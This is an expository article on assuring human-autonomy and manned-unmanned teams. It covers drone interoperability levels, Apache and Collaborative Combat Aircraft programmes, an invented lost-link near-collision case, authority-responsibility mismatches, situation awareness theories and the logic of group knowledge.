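# Human-Autonomy and Manned-Unmanned Teams: Assuring What the Combined System Knows and Does

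## Teams of people and autonomous machines, and what assurance means

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous machine that depend on each other to reach a common goal. For example, a rescuer may work with a drone that surveys the ground and marks where it has detected people. Manned-unmanned teaming, also called crewed-uncrewed teaming, is a form of human-autonomy teaming in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together, as when a pilot directs uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit. Researchers also use the terms "human-machine team" and "human-AI team", and the meanings overlap heavily.

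Safety engineers have well-practised ways of checking an aircraft, a radio or a piece of software against its specification, the written statement of what it must do. But the members of a team can each meet their specifications and still do something dangerous together. Well-founded confidence in a team therefore requires examining all of it, including the people.

### What makes a machine a teammate

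*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have roles and responsibilities and come together for a particular goal. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and can work interdependently with the other members. Tom O'Neill, an organisational psychologist at the University of Calgary, wanted a stricter definition because he found researchers using the term loosely and confusing automation with teaming. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, he requires that every person and autonomous agent have a distinct role that the team recognises, and that the machine have some agency, meaning that it governs part of its own behaviour. He and his co-workers found 76 empirical studies that met their criteria.

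Independence of action most clearly distinguishes a teammate from a tool, which does nothing towards the goal until somebody uses it. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, presented in May 2025, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, most of them from NASA, describe a machine teammate that scans and analyses its surroundings, decides in light of its goal and learns from the result. They say it would act more freely than current systems do. Few machines in service would meet that standard, although many already act for a while without anyone commanding them.

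Interdependence means that members need each other, either to do their own work or to get the result. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, a paper on human-robot teamwork, separates hard dependencies, which the joint task requires, from soft ones, which members take up because they help. A pilot who cannot see behind a ridge has a hard dependency on the drone that can; a second drone that offers another camera angle on the same spot creates a soft one. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments by a scheme from the psychology of human teams, which has four forms of interdependence:

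- In pooled work, each member contributes without interacting with the others.
- In sequential work, one member must act before the next can.
- In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth.
- In intensive work, all the members interact as a unit.

None of the 54 experiments involved pooled work. This is a notable gap because two drones searching neighbouring areas without exchanging messages are doing pooled work, and they share airspace.

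Interdependence also makes a team hard to assess. According to the National Academies, team performance is not an aggregate of individual performances and cannot be broken down into them. Testing the pilot and the drone separately doesn't show how well they will perform together.

The common goal is the vaguest part of the definition. Hughes and Habli ask what sharing a goal with an AI would mean, and whether to look for that goal at the level of the task or the team. A modest answer is that designers give the machine an objective that serves the same mission as the person's. Even then, the two can get in each other's way, for example when an aircraft's objective is to regain radio contact and a pilot's is to finish a search.

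Autonomy differs from automation in how much the machine decides for itself. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe automation as technology that performs a narrow task under conditions its designer or operator fixed beforehand. They describe autonomy as technology that can make decisions without human control, respond to situations its designers did not plan for, and direct some of its own actions towards a goal. They contrast an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. A pilot routinely sets heading and altitude on an autopilot, but would probably be reluctant to fly a dangerous mission on which a drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does and has to trust that the drone will help when it matters.

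Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction between automation and autonomy is partly subjective, because both kinds of machine run algorithms. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, treat autonomy as a higher level of automation. For safety purposes, it seems better to treat the difference as one of degree. The practical issue is how well a person can predict the machine from what they can observe, and prediction can fail even with very simple automation if radio communication stops.

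### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Not everyone accepts that a machine can be a teammate. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI is a tool and that it is an error to regard it as an agent. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni objects to the word "partner" because it anthropomorphises a machine that, unlike a human partner, has no feelings to consider and matters only for its answers. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports the complaint that the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems or give machines credit that people earned.

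Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that a teammate need not resemble a person. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a forum for human-factors specialists, sceptics say that machines lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness, while the other side points to search and rescue teams, which pair people with dogs. Lyons and colleagues add that people have evolved a readiness to cooperate, so treating a machine as a teammate can make joint action more fluid. This psychological argument is plausible, but it concerns how people respond to a machine and does little to show whether that response is wise.

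There is limited evidence that teaming people with machines improves results. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. O'Neill found that human-autonomy teams tended to do worse than all-human ones, though the studies he reviewed used student teams on simulated tasks in laboratories. It is also unclear which experiments count as studies of teams. Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition, which requires uniquely capable machines that people perceive as teammates, would exclude 25 of their 54 experiments (46%). In 18 of those 25, an AI assistant advised one person, who in most cases could have done the whole task alone. The debate continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in a human-factors journal.

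An assessor can leave most of this open, because a machine can endanger the people working with it whatever it is called. Three older requirements are more useful than the label. People who work with a machine need to be able to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* traces these requirements to automation research. The label does matter for regulation, however. Neogi and colleagues point out that current US requirements for flight-deck equipment rest on the traditional view that the aircraft is a tool and the pilot is responsible for its safe operation. If the machine makes some of the decisions, that view no longer describes the system being assessed.

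### Assurance, hazards and situation awareness

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. A pilot may come to rely on a drone after fifty uneventful flights, but those flights support assurance only if someone can explain why future flights should resemble them. Here, assessors treat the team's people, machines, communication links, displays and procedures as one combined system.

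An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions that support it. The claim might be that two aircraft will stay at least 500 metres apart throughout a mission. Simulations and flight tests might supply the evidence, and one assumption might be that the pilot always sees where both aircraft are. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer challenge it. If it is false, the claim loses its support even if every test result is correct.

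A hazard is a system state that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to a loss, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. For example, two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state because a gust or an ill-timed turn could make them collide. A hazard can arise while everything works, and a radio can fail without creating one if a spare takes over. Much of aviation safety practice nonetheless starts from failure. Neogi and colleagues describe a general US rule under which designers must limit how often equipment enters states that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and must alert the crew to such failures. The rule is sensible, but it offers little help with hazards that arise without a failure.

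CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project page from a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that current assurance methods, such as the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, do not meet the needs of human-machine teams. It also states that no method links the properties people want of the whole system to software or control requirements that engineers can verify. People proposing a project have an incentive to make the gap look wide, and Neogi and colleagues report research that closes parts of it. Still, both sources place the difficulty in the step from the parts to the whole system.

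People also need an accurate picture of what is happening, usually called situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which the National Academies adopt. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. For a pilot, seeing a symbol on a map is level 1, recognising it as an aircraft on a search is level 2, and expecting it to cross the coast in two minutes is level 3. Each level builds on the one before, so a pilot who reasons correctly from an outdated symbol can still make a false projection. Endsley found 47 studies, in various fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. In a team, there is also the question of which member needs to know what.

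### An invented example: forty seconds without a link

In this invented example, a pilot in a crewed aircraft directs two uncrewed aircraft, A and B, in a search for a missing boat but is too far away to see either of them. Aircraft A plans its own route within an area the pilot has assigned and reports that route over a radio link. Aircraft B circles in reserve. Both fly at 40 metres per second and at the same height, neither can detect the other, and they exchange no messages directly. The mission rules require 500 metres between them.

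Each part has a reasonable specification. After ten seconds without a link, A must leave its search route and follow a stored lost-link route east to a place with better reception. The pilot's display must show the last route received from each aircraft. It must warn the pilot only when a link has been down for 60 seconds, since short dropouts are common and constant warnings would be distracting. Under the procedure, the pilot compares any new path with the displayed routes and sends an aircraft along it if it stays at least 500 metres from them.

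Then A loses its link for 40 seconds. The distances below ignore the width of A's turn.

| Seconds after link loss | Aircraft A | Display's route for A | Pilot and aircraft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flies north on its search route | North | B circles in reserve |
| 10 | Turns east onto its lost-link route | North | B circles in reserve |
| 20 | Is 400 m east of its search route | North | Pilot sees 1,000 m of clearance and sends B north |
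| 29 | Is 760 m east of its search route | North | B comes within about 500 m of A |
| 37 | Is 1,080 m east of its search route, having crossed B's path two seconds earlier | North | B is less than 150 m from A |
| 40 | Regains its link | East, along the lost-link route | Pilot learns where A is, after the closest approach |

Aircraft A followed its lost-link route correctly, the display correctly showed the last route it had received, and the pilot followed the procedure correctly. Aircraft B went where the pilot sent it. Even so, the team was in a hazardous state from about second 29, and only timing prevented a collision. If the pilot had sent B five seconds earlier, both aircraft would have reached the same point at second 35. The hazard required no learning or sophisticated judgement from the machine, since flying a stored route is plain automation.

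The 60-second delay before the warning is dangerous only in combination with A's ten-second timer and a procedure that relies on displayed routes. A shorter delay would have helped, but the same display would have done no harm here if A had kept to its search route for a full minute. An engineer reviewing the display's specification alone would have had no reason to reject it. The combined system lacked a requirement that nobody send an aircraft into space that another might have entered since its last report.

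The case raises two questions about any such team. The first is what the combined system knew. Aircraft A's computer held its true position, the mission plan contained the lost-link route, and the pilot knew where B was going. Together these facts were enough to reveal the conflict at second 20, nine seconds before the aircraft came too close, but no single member had all of them.

The other question is what the combined system did. It turned A east and sent B north, and each manoeuvre would have been safe without the other. Better knowledge alone does not guarantee that the combined action is safe, because two members who both see a conflict can still turn the same way to avoid it.

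## How the teams are built: links, authority and responsibility

In the search example, the pilot could direct aircraft A only while the radio link worked, and no rule determined who had to keep A and B apart when the link failed. Designers of a manned-unmanned team have to decide what the members can send one another, who may act on it, and who is responsible for the result.

### The data link and the levels of interoperability

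An uncrewed aircraft exchanges data with a control station, usually on the ground, over a radio data link. The aircraft sends payload data, such as video from its camera, and its own status, including position, speed, fuel and faults. The station sends commands to point the sensors and to change the route, height or speed. A crewed aircraft joins the team by gaining access to some or all of this traffic.

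The NATO standard STANAG 4586 defines five levels of interoperability by how much of the traffic a station can use. The station can be a cockpit.

- At level 1, the station receives the drone's sensor data indirectly, through another station.
- At level 2, it receives the data directly from the drone.
- At level 3, it also controls the sensors and any other payload.
- At level 4, it also controls the drone's flight, except for launch and landing.
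- At level 5, it controls everything, including launch and landing.

The US Army's Apache attack helicopter moved through most of these levels. The Army's *Unmanned aircraft soar with new capabilities for Apache teaming* reports that drones began sending video to helicopter pilots through a ground station in 2007, which corresponds to level 1. AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft* (2012) describes the next steps. Block II Apaches could receive streaming video from drones, at level 2. The Block III version, now the AH-64E, added a two-way link for levels 3 and 4. In operational tests, its crews used the link to steer a Gray Eagle, a large surveillance drone that can carry weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Van Riper's *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (2014) puts the link's range at more than 50 kilometres.

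At level 4, a ground crew still launches and lands the Gray Eagle, so on each flight that an Apache takes over, control passes to the helicopter and then back to the ground. The ground crew stays involved while the Apache has control. Sean Gilpin, who led the Army's level 4 work, described the ground station operator as a third crew member for the two-seat Apache (UPI, 2014).

Control of a single drone can also be split. The U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG* describes a test in which an Apache pilot took level 3 control of a Shadow drone and used its payload to survey a target and mark it with a laser. Level 3 doesn't include flight control, so the pilot depended on someone else to keep the Shadow where its laser could reach the target.

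The U.S. Army, which bought the paired aircraft, credits the pairing with shortening the delay between a sensor finding a target and a crew firing at it. It also says the pairing has added far more in combat than the separate aircraft would have.

A level of interoperability describes access to a drone. According to the scope statement in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, complying with the NATO standard makes full interoperability possible but doesn't by itself achieve it. The standard doesn't cover the operators' proficiency or the concept of operations, which is the plan for who uses the aircraft and how. The levels also don't distinguish how much a drone decides for itself. A pilot who enters every waypoint and a pilot who tells a drone to search the eastern half of a bay may both be working at level 4, but the second has much less idea where the drone will be in two minutes.

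### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in late 2026

The US Air Force is buying drones of the second kind, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). These uncrewed jets will fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, from the cockpit. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave high-level directives and the drone's onboard software interpreted them and carried them out in real time as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

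The drone's software now has to interpret its orders. A waypoint leaves little to interpret, but a directive lets the software choose among many paths that would all count as obeying. The flight showed that the chain from cockpit to drone works. An assessor would also want to know how often the software does what the pilot meant, which a single demonstration can't show.

In November, CCAs flew together for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that they used Shield AI's Hivemind software to hold a formation and carry out tactics against opponents beyond visual range. In a formation, each drone has to respond to the other drones as well as to a person.

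The aircraft are in production but not yet in operational service. Trevithick (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, that the Air Force has ordered both the Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance. It expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032; Stassis gives a planned total of 1,000. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air, and F-35 and F-47 pilots are due to follow. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to hand control of a drone to another service during a mission.

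It is unclear how many drones each pilot will direct. Trevithick cites past proposals ranging from three to eight per fighter, and a general's warning that the data could overwhelm pilots. Larger groups also need more coordination among the drones, because any two can get in each other's way, as A and B did. A group of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from three drones to eight raises the number of pairs from 3 to 28. A pilot is unlikely to watch 28 pairs, so at the higher ratios the drones would mostly have to keep themselves apart.

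### Several operators, many aircraft

Civil operators face a related problem, written *m*:*N*, in which *m* people share responsibility for *N* aircraft. In parcel delivery, for example, three people in a control room might supervise 24 small drones. That is eight drones each, the same as the highest ratio proposed for the CCA, but none of the three has an aircraft of their own to fly. A drone may pass from one operator to another when a shift ends or someone gets busy, so the team must also keep track of who is responsible for each drone.

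Neogi and colleagues say the operators in such a team should have synchronised access to the same data and a way to share tasks. They add that people with too little to do respond slowly, so the displays have to show enough to keep the operators engaged without overwhelming them. As of May 2025, US operators of small drones were obtaining approval for m:N flights case by case, through waivers from Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for small drones. Neogi and colleagues expect approvals to proceed from low-risk operations to riskier ones, with each stage supplying evidence for the next.

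### Seven dimensions of structure

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for comparing teams as different as an Apache crew with a Gray Eagle, a fighter pilot with eight jets and a room of delivery supervisors. In this vocabulary, a controller is any person or machine that acts on something and receives feedback about it. A controller chooses its actions using its situation model, meaning its current representation of the world, the task, its teammates and itself. The paper's taxonomy describes the structure of an interaction between controllers along seven dimensions. The right-hand column below applies the taxonomy to the invented search team.

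| Dimension | Possible values | In the search team |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Human-human, human-machine or machine-machine | The pilot with each drone; A with B |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer or a mix | The pilot supervises both drones; A and B are peers |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | All three cooperate |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Local: each drone has a link to the pilot but none to the other drone |
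| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation) or none (prediction only) | Messages between pilot and drones; none between A and B |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | The mission plan prescribes them |
| Developmental origins | Designed together or meeting in the field | Designed together, for one mission |

Values can differ between pairs of members in the same team. The pilot's links suggest that the search team is well connected, and its weakness appears only in the entries for A and B.

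The last dimension matters for the CCA because one pilot may be in charge of aircraft from two manufacturers. According to Trevithick, the Air Force is developing open data links and a common software library for the programme. These should make the aircraft behave more as if one team had designed them.

### Nine dynamics of collaborative control

The other half of the framework describes what controllers do together while the system is running. Kopeikin and colleagues identify nine dynamics, illustrated here with simple invented examples:

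- Cognitive alignment: controllers bring their situation models into agreement. A pilot and a drone settle on the same position for a drifting boat.
- Lateral coordination: controllers arrange their actions directly with each other. Two drones agree which of them will pass above the other.
- Mutually closing control loops: controllers each supply part of what it takes to control something. A drone tracks a target and a helicopter crew aims using the drone's data.
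- Shared authority: more than one controller may take the same action. Both a pilot and a ground operator can turn a drone's camera.
- Transfer of authority: one controller hands an action over to another. A ground crew passes a drone to an Apache after take-off.
- Dynamic authority: what a controller may do changes during the mission. A drone may choose its own route once it loses its link.
- Dynamic hierarchy: the order of command changes. A second pilot takes over the lead when the first has to turn back.
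- Dynamic membership: controllers join or leave. A third drone arrives halfway through a search.
- Dynamic connectivity: links form and break. A drone flies behind a ridge and loses contact.

The researchers illustrate an interaction with ACAS X, a family of systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. When two equipped aircraft converge, their units coordinate so that the crews don't dodge the same way. For example, one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A and B had no such lateral coordination. They lost their link for 40 seconds, and in that time A's authority to leave its search route took effect and the pilot's situation model diverged from A's.

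To find out how common the dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including drone light shows, flight formations and single pilots helped by a ground station. They found examples of each of the nine dynamics. Systems not yet in service tended to combine more of the dynamics than those in service.

The researchers point out that their sample does not represent aerospace systems in general. They found most of the systems in the literature on teaming, which favours ambitious concepts, and a proposal can include any number of dynamics before anyone has to make them work. So the gap between fielded and unfielded systems may be smaller than the sample suggests, or some of the ambitious designs may never fly. The finding that designers are attempting all nine dynamics is better supported, since it needs only one real design for each. The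 researchers' 2023 presentation also lists manned-unmanned aircraft teaming as a concept nobody had fielded. The Army already had Apaches that could control Gray Eagles, so the researchers presumably meant closer collaboration, of the kind the Air Force has now ordered.

Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, later built a hazard analysis method, STPA-Teaming, on the same nine dynamics.

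### When one member acts and another answers for it

Authority is permission to act, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. An authority-responsibility mismatch arises when one member has the authority and another has the responsibility. In the search team, the pilot was responsible for keeping the aircraft 500 metres apart, but A had authority to leave its route without asking.

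Neogi and colleagues give the example of electric aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. These can be hard to control while slowing from winged flight to a hover, so engineers have proposed an automated hover mode. It might, for instance, engage by itself below a certain speed or slow the aircraft to a chosen hover point. In each case the automation flies the manoeuvre, but the pilot remains responsible for it and must now monitor the displays to see what the automation is doing.

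A simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State, described by Neogi and colleagues, suggests how demanding that exchange can be. The group modelled a day of cookie deliveries with several agents and five electric drones, which made 60 flights over 30 missions. One drone had a degraded battery and, unless somebody noticed, would eventually set off with too little energy to finish a flight. The software generated monitoring tasks wherever authority and responsibility fell to different agents, and the group compared basic, full and extended forms of monitoring. None detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy varied with which agents held which information and when they checked. Monitoring also added to the agents' workload and to the data they had to send each other.

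The study used computer models as agents, so it can't show how well people pay attention. A human supervisor might get bored and do worse, or might notice something odd that the model could not represent. But the study does show that even a monitor that never tires can miss a fault if the data are in the wrong place or arrive at the wrong time.

Monitoring is also the work operators are most likely to neglect, because askipped check goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong, while a late delivery does not. When the simulated agents became busy, they delayed their monitoring until it was no longer useful. Airlines guard against this through crew resource management, a set of practices for cockpit cooperation that explicitly requires crew members to cross-check one another. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need an equivalent.

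People may still be suited to some kinds of monitoring. The Fitts report, usually cited to show that people monitor machines badly, called them poor *passive* monitors. Neogi and colleagues use the distinction between passive and active monitoring to separate fixed human limits from the effects of badly designed tasks. A supervisor who must compare each drone's battery level with the energy its next flight needs is monitoring actively, and may do better than one who waits for a warning light.

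Designers can also state authority explicitly as requirements. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories, two of which deal with authority. "Control and coordination" covers who does what during operation, for example whether a person must authorise a restart after a failure. "Team capabilities and authority" covers permanent limits, including a person's power to override the machine. In the hover example, a rule about who may switch the mode on belongs to the first category, and the pilot's power to cancel the mode belongs to the second. The six categories also fit 412 of 448 further requirements (92%), which suggests that the taxonomy is reasonably complete.

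An override is useful only to someone who can use it in time. Neogi and colleagues say it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do if the system controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft failed catastrophically. A pilot needs awareness of the problem, enough time and the right skill, and automation can reduce all three. Assigning responsibility to a person who lacks them determines who is blamed but does not remove the hazard.

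Designers can't easily remove the person either. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. The research covered only successful rescues, so it doesn't measure how often pilots fail, but it shows that some rescues depend on actions that no designer had written down.

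### Working out who depends on whom

One traditional way to divide work is to list what people do better and what machines do better, then assign each task accordingly. Neogi and colleagues object that such lists consider the person or the machine but overlook how they work together. A list might assign navigation to the drone because it navigates well, but omit the pilot's need to know where the drone is going.

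Interdependence analysis starts from the joint task instead. The analyst breaks the task into steps and asks, for each step, who can perform it, who could help, and what the two would need from each other. The answers become design requirements for observability, predictability and directability, which are the technical names for the older needs to see, predict and direct what a teammate does.

In the search mission, A might detect an object in the water, and the team must find out whether it is the missing boat.

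| Step | Who performs it and who helps | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | A performs it; the pilot can check the image | The pilot sees the image and A's confidence score | The pilot knows which objects A tends to miss | The pilot can make A look again |
| Fly closer | A performs it; the pilot keeps A and B apart | The pilot sees A's position | The pilot sees A's path before it turns | The pilot can change or stop the approach |
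| Decide whether it is the boat | The pilot decides; A supplies close-up images | A receives confirmation that the pilot is reviewing them | A has a time by which to expect an answer | A can prompt the pilot before fuel runs low |

In the last row, the machine depends on the person, the reverse of the other rows. If the pilot becomes busy and never answers, A could circle until it has to return home, leaving the rest of its area unsearched.

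The second row contains a hard dependency. A cannot detect B, so the pilot has to keep them apart, which requires knowing A's path in advance. In the original example, the display met this need only while the link worked. An analyst who filled in the table for a normal flight would have missed the problem unless they filled it in again for a lost link. Without a link, the pilot can neither observe A nor direct it, but can still predict its path, because the mission plan contains the route A will follow. A display that drew this route as soon as the link had been silent for ten seconds would have shown the pilot the conflict before B set off.

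The table has no column for time, however. It records that the pilot needs A's path but not how soon.

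## What it means for a team to know something

When the pilot sent aircraft B north, no member of the team knew about the conflict. The team knew about it only in the sense that its members, between them, had the information that should have stopped the order. An assessor who confuses these two kinds of knowing could approve a team that stores every fact it needs but doesn't get those facts to whoever has to act.

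### Team awareness and shared awareness

In 1995 Endsley defined *team situation awareness* as the degree to which every member has the situation awareness that their own responsibilities require. As the National Academies point out, it isn't enough for some members to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not. The pilot in the search was responsible for keeping A and B apart but didn't know where A was going, so the team's awareness on that point was poor even though A had its own route.

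*Shared situation awareness*, which Endsley and Jones defined in 2001, is narrower. It is the degree to which members have the same awareness of those matters that more than one of them needs to know. For the search team, the needs might look like this:

| Matter | Pilot | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's path for the next two minutes | Needs it | Needs it | – |
| B's path for the next two minutes | Needs it | – | Needs it |
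| Ground already searched | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it, in case it takes over |
| A's fuel | Needs the minutes of flight left | Needs the exact quantity | – |
| Wind at A's height | – | Needs it | – |

Every row except the wind requires some shared awareness, though the pilot and A need different amounts of detail about fuel. Sending every reading to every member would make the pilot's job harder, because the two flight paths would be mixed in with wind speeds and engine temperatures.

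Both definitions depend on a list of who needs what, and the list can be wrong. The dash in B's column for A's path is acceptable only while the pilot is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. If the designers gave that job to B, the dash would be a dangerous omission. Members can also have shared awareness of something false, because the definition requires only that they agree.

The National Academies cite studies in which team awareness and shared awareness each predicted team performance. But much of the underlying theory comes from all-human teams, and the Academies list how much shared awareness people need with AI systems as an open research question.

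### What each member has to keep track of

A situation model is a member's current picture, while a mental model is a longer-lasting understanding of how things generally work. "A turns east after ten seconds without a link" belongs in a mental model, and "A's link has been silent for fourteen seconds" belongs in a situation model. The pilot may well have learned the rule before take-off, but it was no help in the air because the display would not report the silence for another 46 seconds.

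The National Academies describe what the situation models of people and AI systems must cover. The table applies their account to the search.

| Part of the model | Pilot | Aircraft A |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Weather, coastline, other air traffic | Wind, terrain, objects in view of its camera |
| Task and current roles | Areas still to search, who has each one, the mode each aircraft is in | Its area, its mode, who may give it orders |
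| Teammates | Where A and B are going, what A tends to miss | Whether the pilot is receiving its reports and has time to answer |
| Self | Workload, fatigue | Faults, fuel, confidence in its detections |

When roles never changed, a team member could learn them once, but if people and machines hand tasks to each other during a mission, each member has to keep track of who is doing what.

A's model of its teammate was limited. Its computer registered that the link was down, which implied that the pilot's information about A was going out of date, but its software neither inferred this nor chose a safer manoeuvre because of it.

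For assurance purposes, a machine knows a fact if it has an internal state that accurately represents the fact and that it can use to choose its actions. Saying that an aircraft "knows" its position therefore implies nothing about consciousness. The National Academies similarly use AI "self-awareness" to mean only that a system tracks its own performance and capabilities.

An accurate fuel reading that goes only into a maintenance log doesn't meet this standard, because the flight software can't use it. Accuracy also has to be more than luck. The pilot's display would have shown A flying north whether or not A had turned, so if A had stayed on course, the display would have been right but the pilot would have had no good reason to believe it.

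Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that autonomous systems lack three things needed to share awareness with a person: a range of responses as varied as the situations they meet, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a feedback signal that works like pain or pleasure. Their argument is conceptual and assumes that sharing awareness means sharing meanings as well as information. Under Endsley and Jones's less demanding definition, a machine needs only the right content on the matters it has in common with the person. The point about meaning is still useful. If A labels any hull-shaped object "boat" and the pilot takes "boat" to mean the missing one, they have different pictures of the search even though they use the same word.

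### Distributed awareness and the dispute with Endsley

In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed a theory of *distributed situation awareness*, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment working on a task. In this theory, each agent, human or not, holds the part that suits its role, and awareness passes between agents through *transactions*, such as a radio call or a glance at an instrument.

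The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins's 1995 description of how airliner crews handle landing speeds shows the appeal of this idea. The crew looks up the speeds for the aircraft's weight and sets small markers at those speeds around the airspeed dial. Neither pilot then has to remember the numbers, so a study of either pilot's memory would miss how the pilots and instruments together keep track of them.

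Stanton and Salmon also prefer the term *compatible* awareness. Two people looking at the same symbol will understand it differently because they have different jobs, and the system can work well as long as their understandings fit together.

Endsley and her critics debated this in 2015 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Endsley objected that a display or a checklist holds information but isn't aware of anything, since awareness includes understanding a situation and projecting how it will develop. She also said that her critics had misread her theory as one about individuals, when it had covered teams for 20 years and had never required everyone to have the same picture. Stanton, Salmon and Guy Walker replied that modern systems need a theory that treats the system as a whole. They have argued elsewhere that saying a pilot "lost situation awareness" can put the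 blame for a failure of the whole system on one person.

Usage has not settled the matter. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, covered 2,860 studies and attribute situation awareness to individual people and machines as well as to teams and whole systems. An assessor will want to know what each theory would have them look at:

| | Endsley | Stanton, Salmon and colleagues |
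|---|---|---|
| Where awareness is | In each member | In the system |
| What to ask | Does each member have what their job requires? | Does information reach whoever uses it, in time and in a usable form? |
| What to inspect | The needs of each role, people's answers to questions about the situation, the machines' internal states | Messages, displays, procedures and the path that information takes through them |
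| What this finds in the search | The pilot had the wrong path for A | A's reports stopped at the radio link, and nothing carried the stored lost-link route to the display |

These findings describe the same failure, and an assessor has reason to look for both. The answer to Endsley's question should determine whether the team is acceptable, because information can prevent a collision only if it reaches a member who can act on it. Tracing the information is the better way to find what to fix.

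### The logic of group knowledge

Computer scientists faced a similar problem with networks of computers, in which each machine can act only on what it has stored or received. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives exact definitions of what a group knows. Under these definitions, a member's knowledge depends only on its history, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since, and only true things count as known. The pilot *believed* that A was flying north but did not know it, because A was not.

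In the definitions below, φ (the Greek letter phi) stands for any fact:

- *Kᵢφ*: member *i* knows φ.
- *Dφ*, distributed knowledge: someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
- *Sφ*: someone in the group knows φ.
- *Eφ*: everyone in the group knows φ.
- *E²φ*: everyone knows that everyone knows φ. *E³φ* adds another "everyone knows that", and so on.
- *Cφ*, common knowledge: *Eφ*, *E²φ*, *E³φ* and all the further levels hold, without end.

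Each kind of knowledge implies the weaker ones. Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge.

A puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss shows that the difference between *E* and *E²* can change what people are able to do. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows it.

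Now their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either child can prove that they themselves are muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. Their father told them only what each already knew, but they could not have worked out the answer if he had told each child in private instead of in front of the other.

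#### Why an unreliable link cannot create common knowledge

In another classic problem, two generals on separate hills want to attack an enemy in the valley between them. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn but can't tell whether it arrived. The second sends a confirmation and can't tell whether that arrived either.

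No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some exchange of messages did work. The general who sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message goes missing. But then the last message wasn't needed, and a shorter exchange would have worked. Repeating the argument removes every message, which leaves two generals attacking without having communicated.

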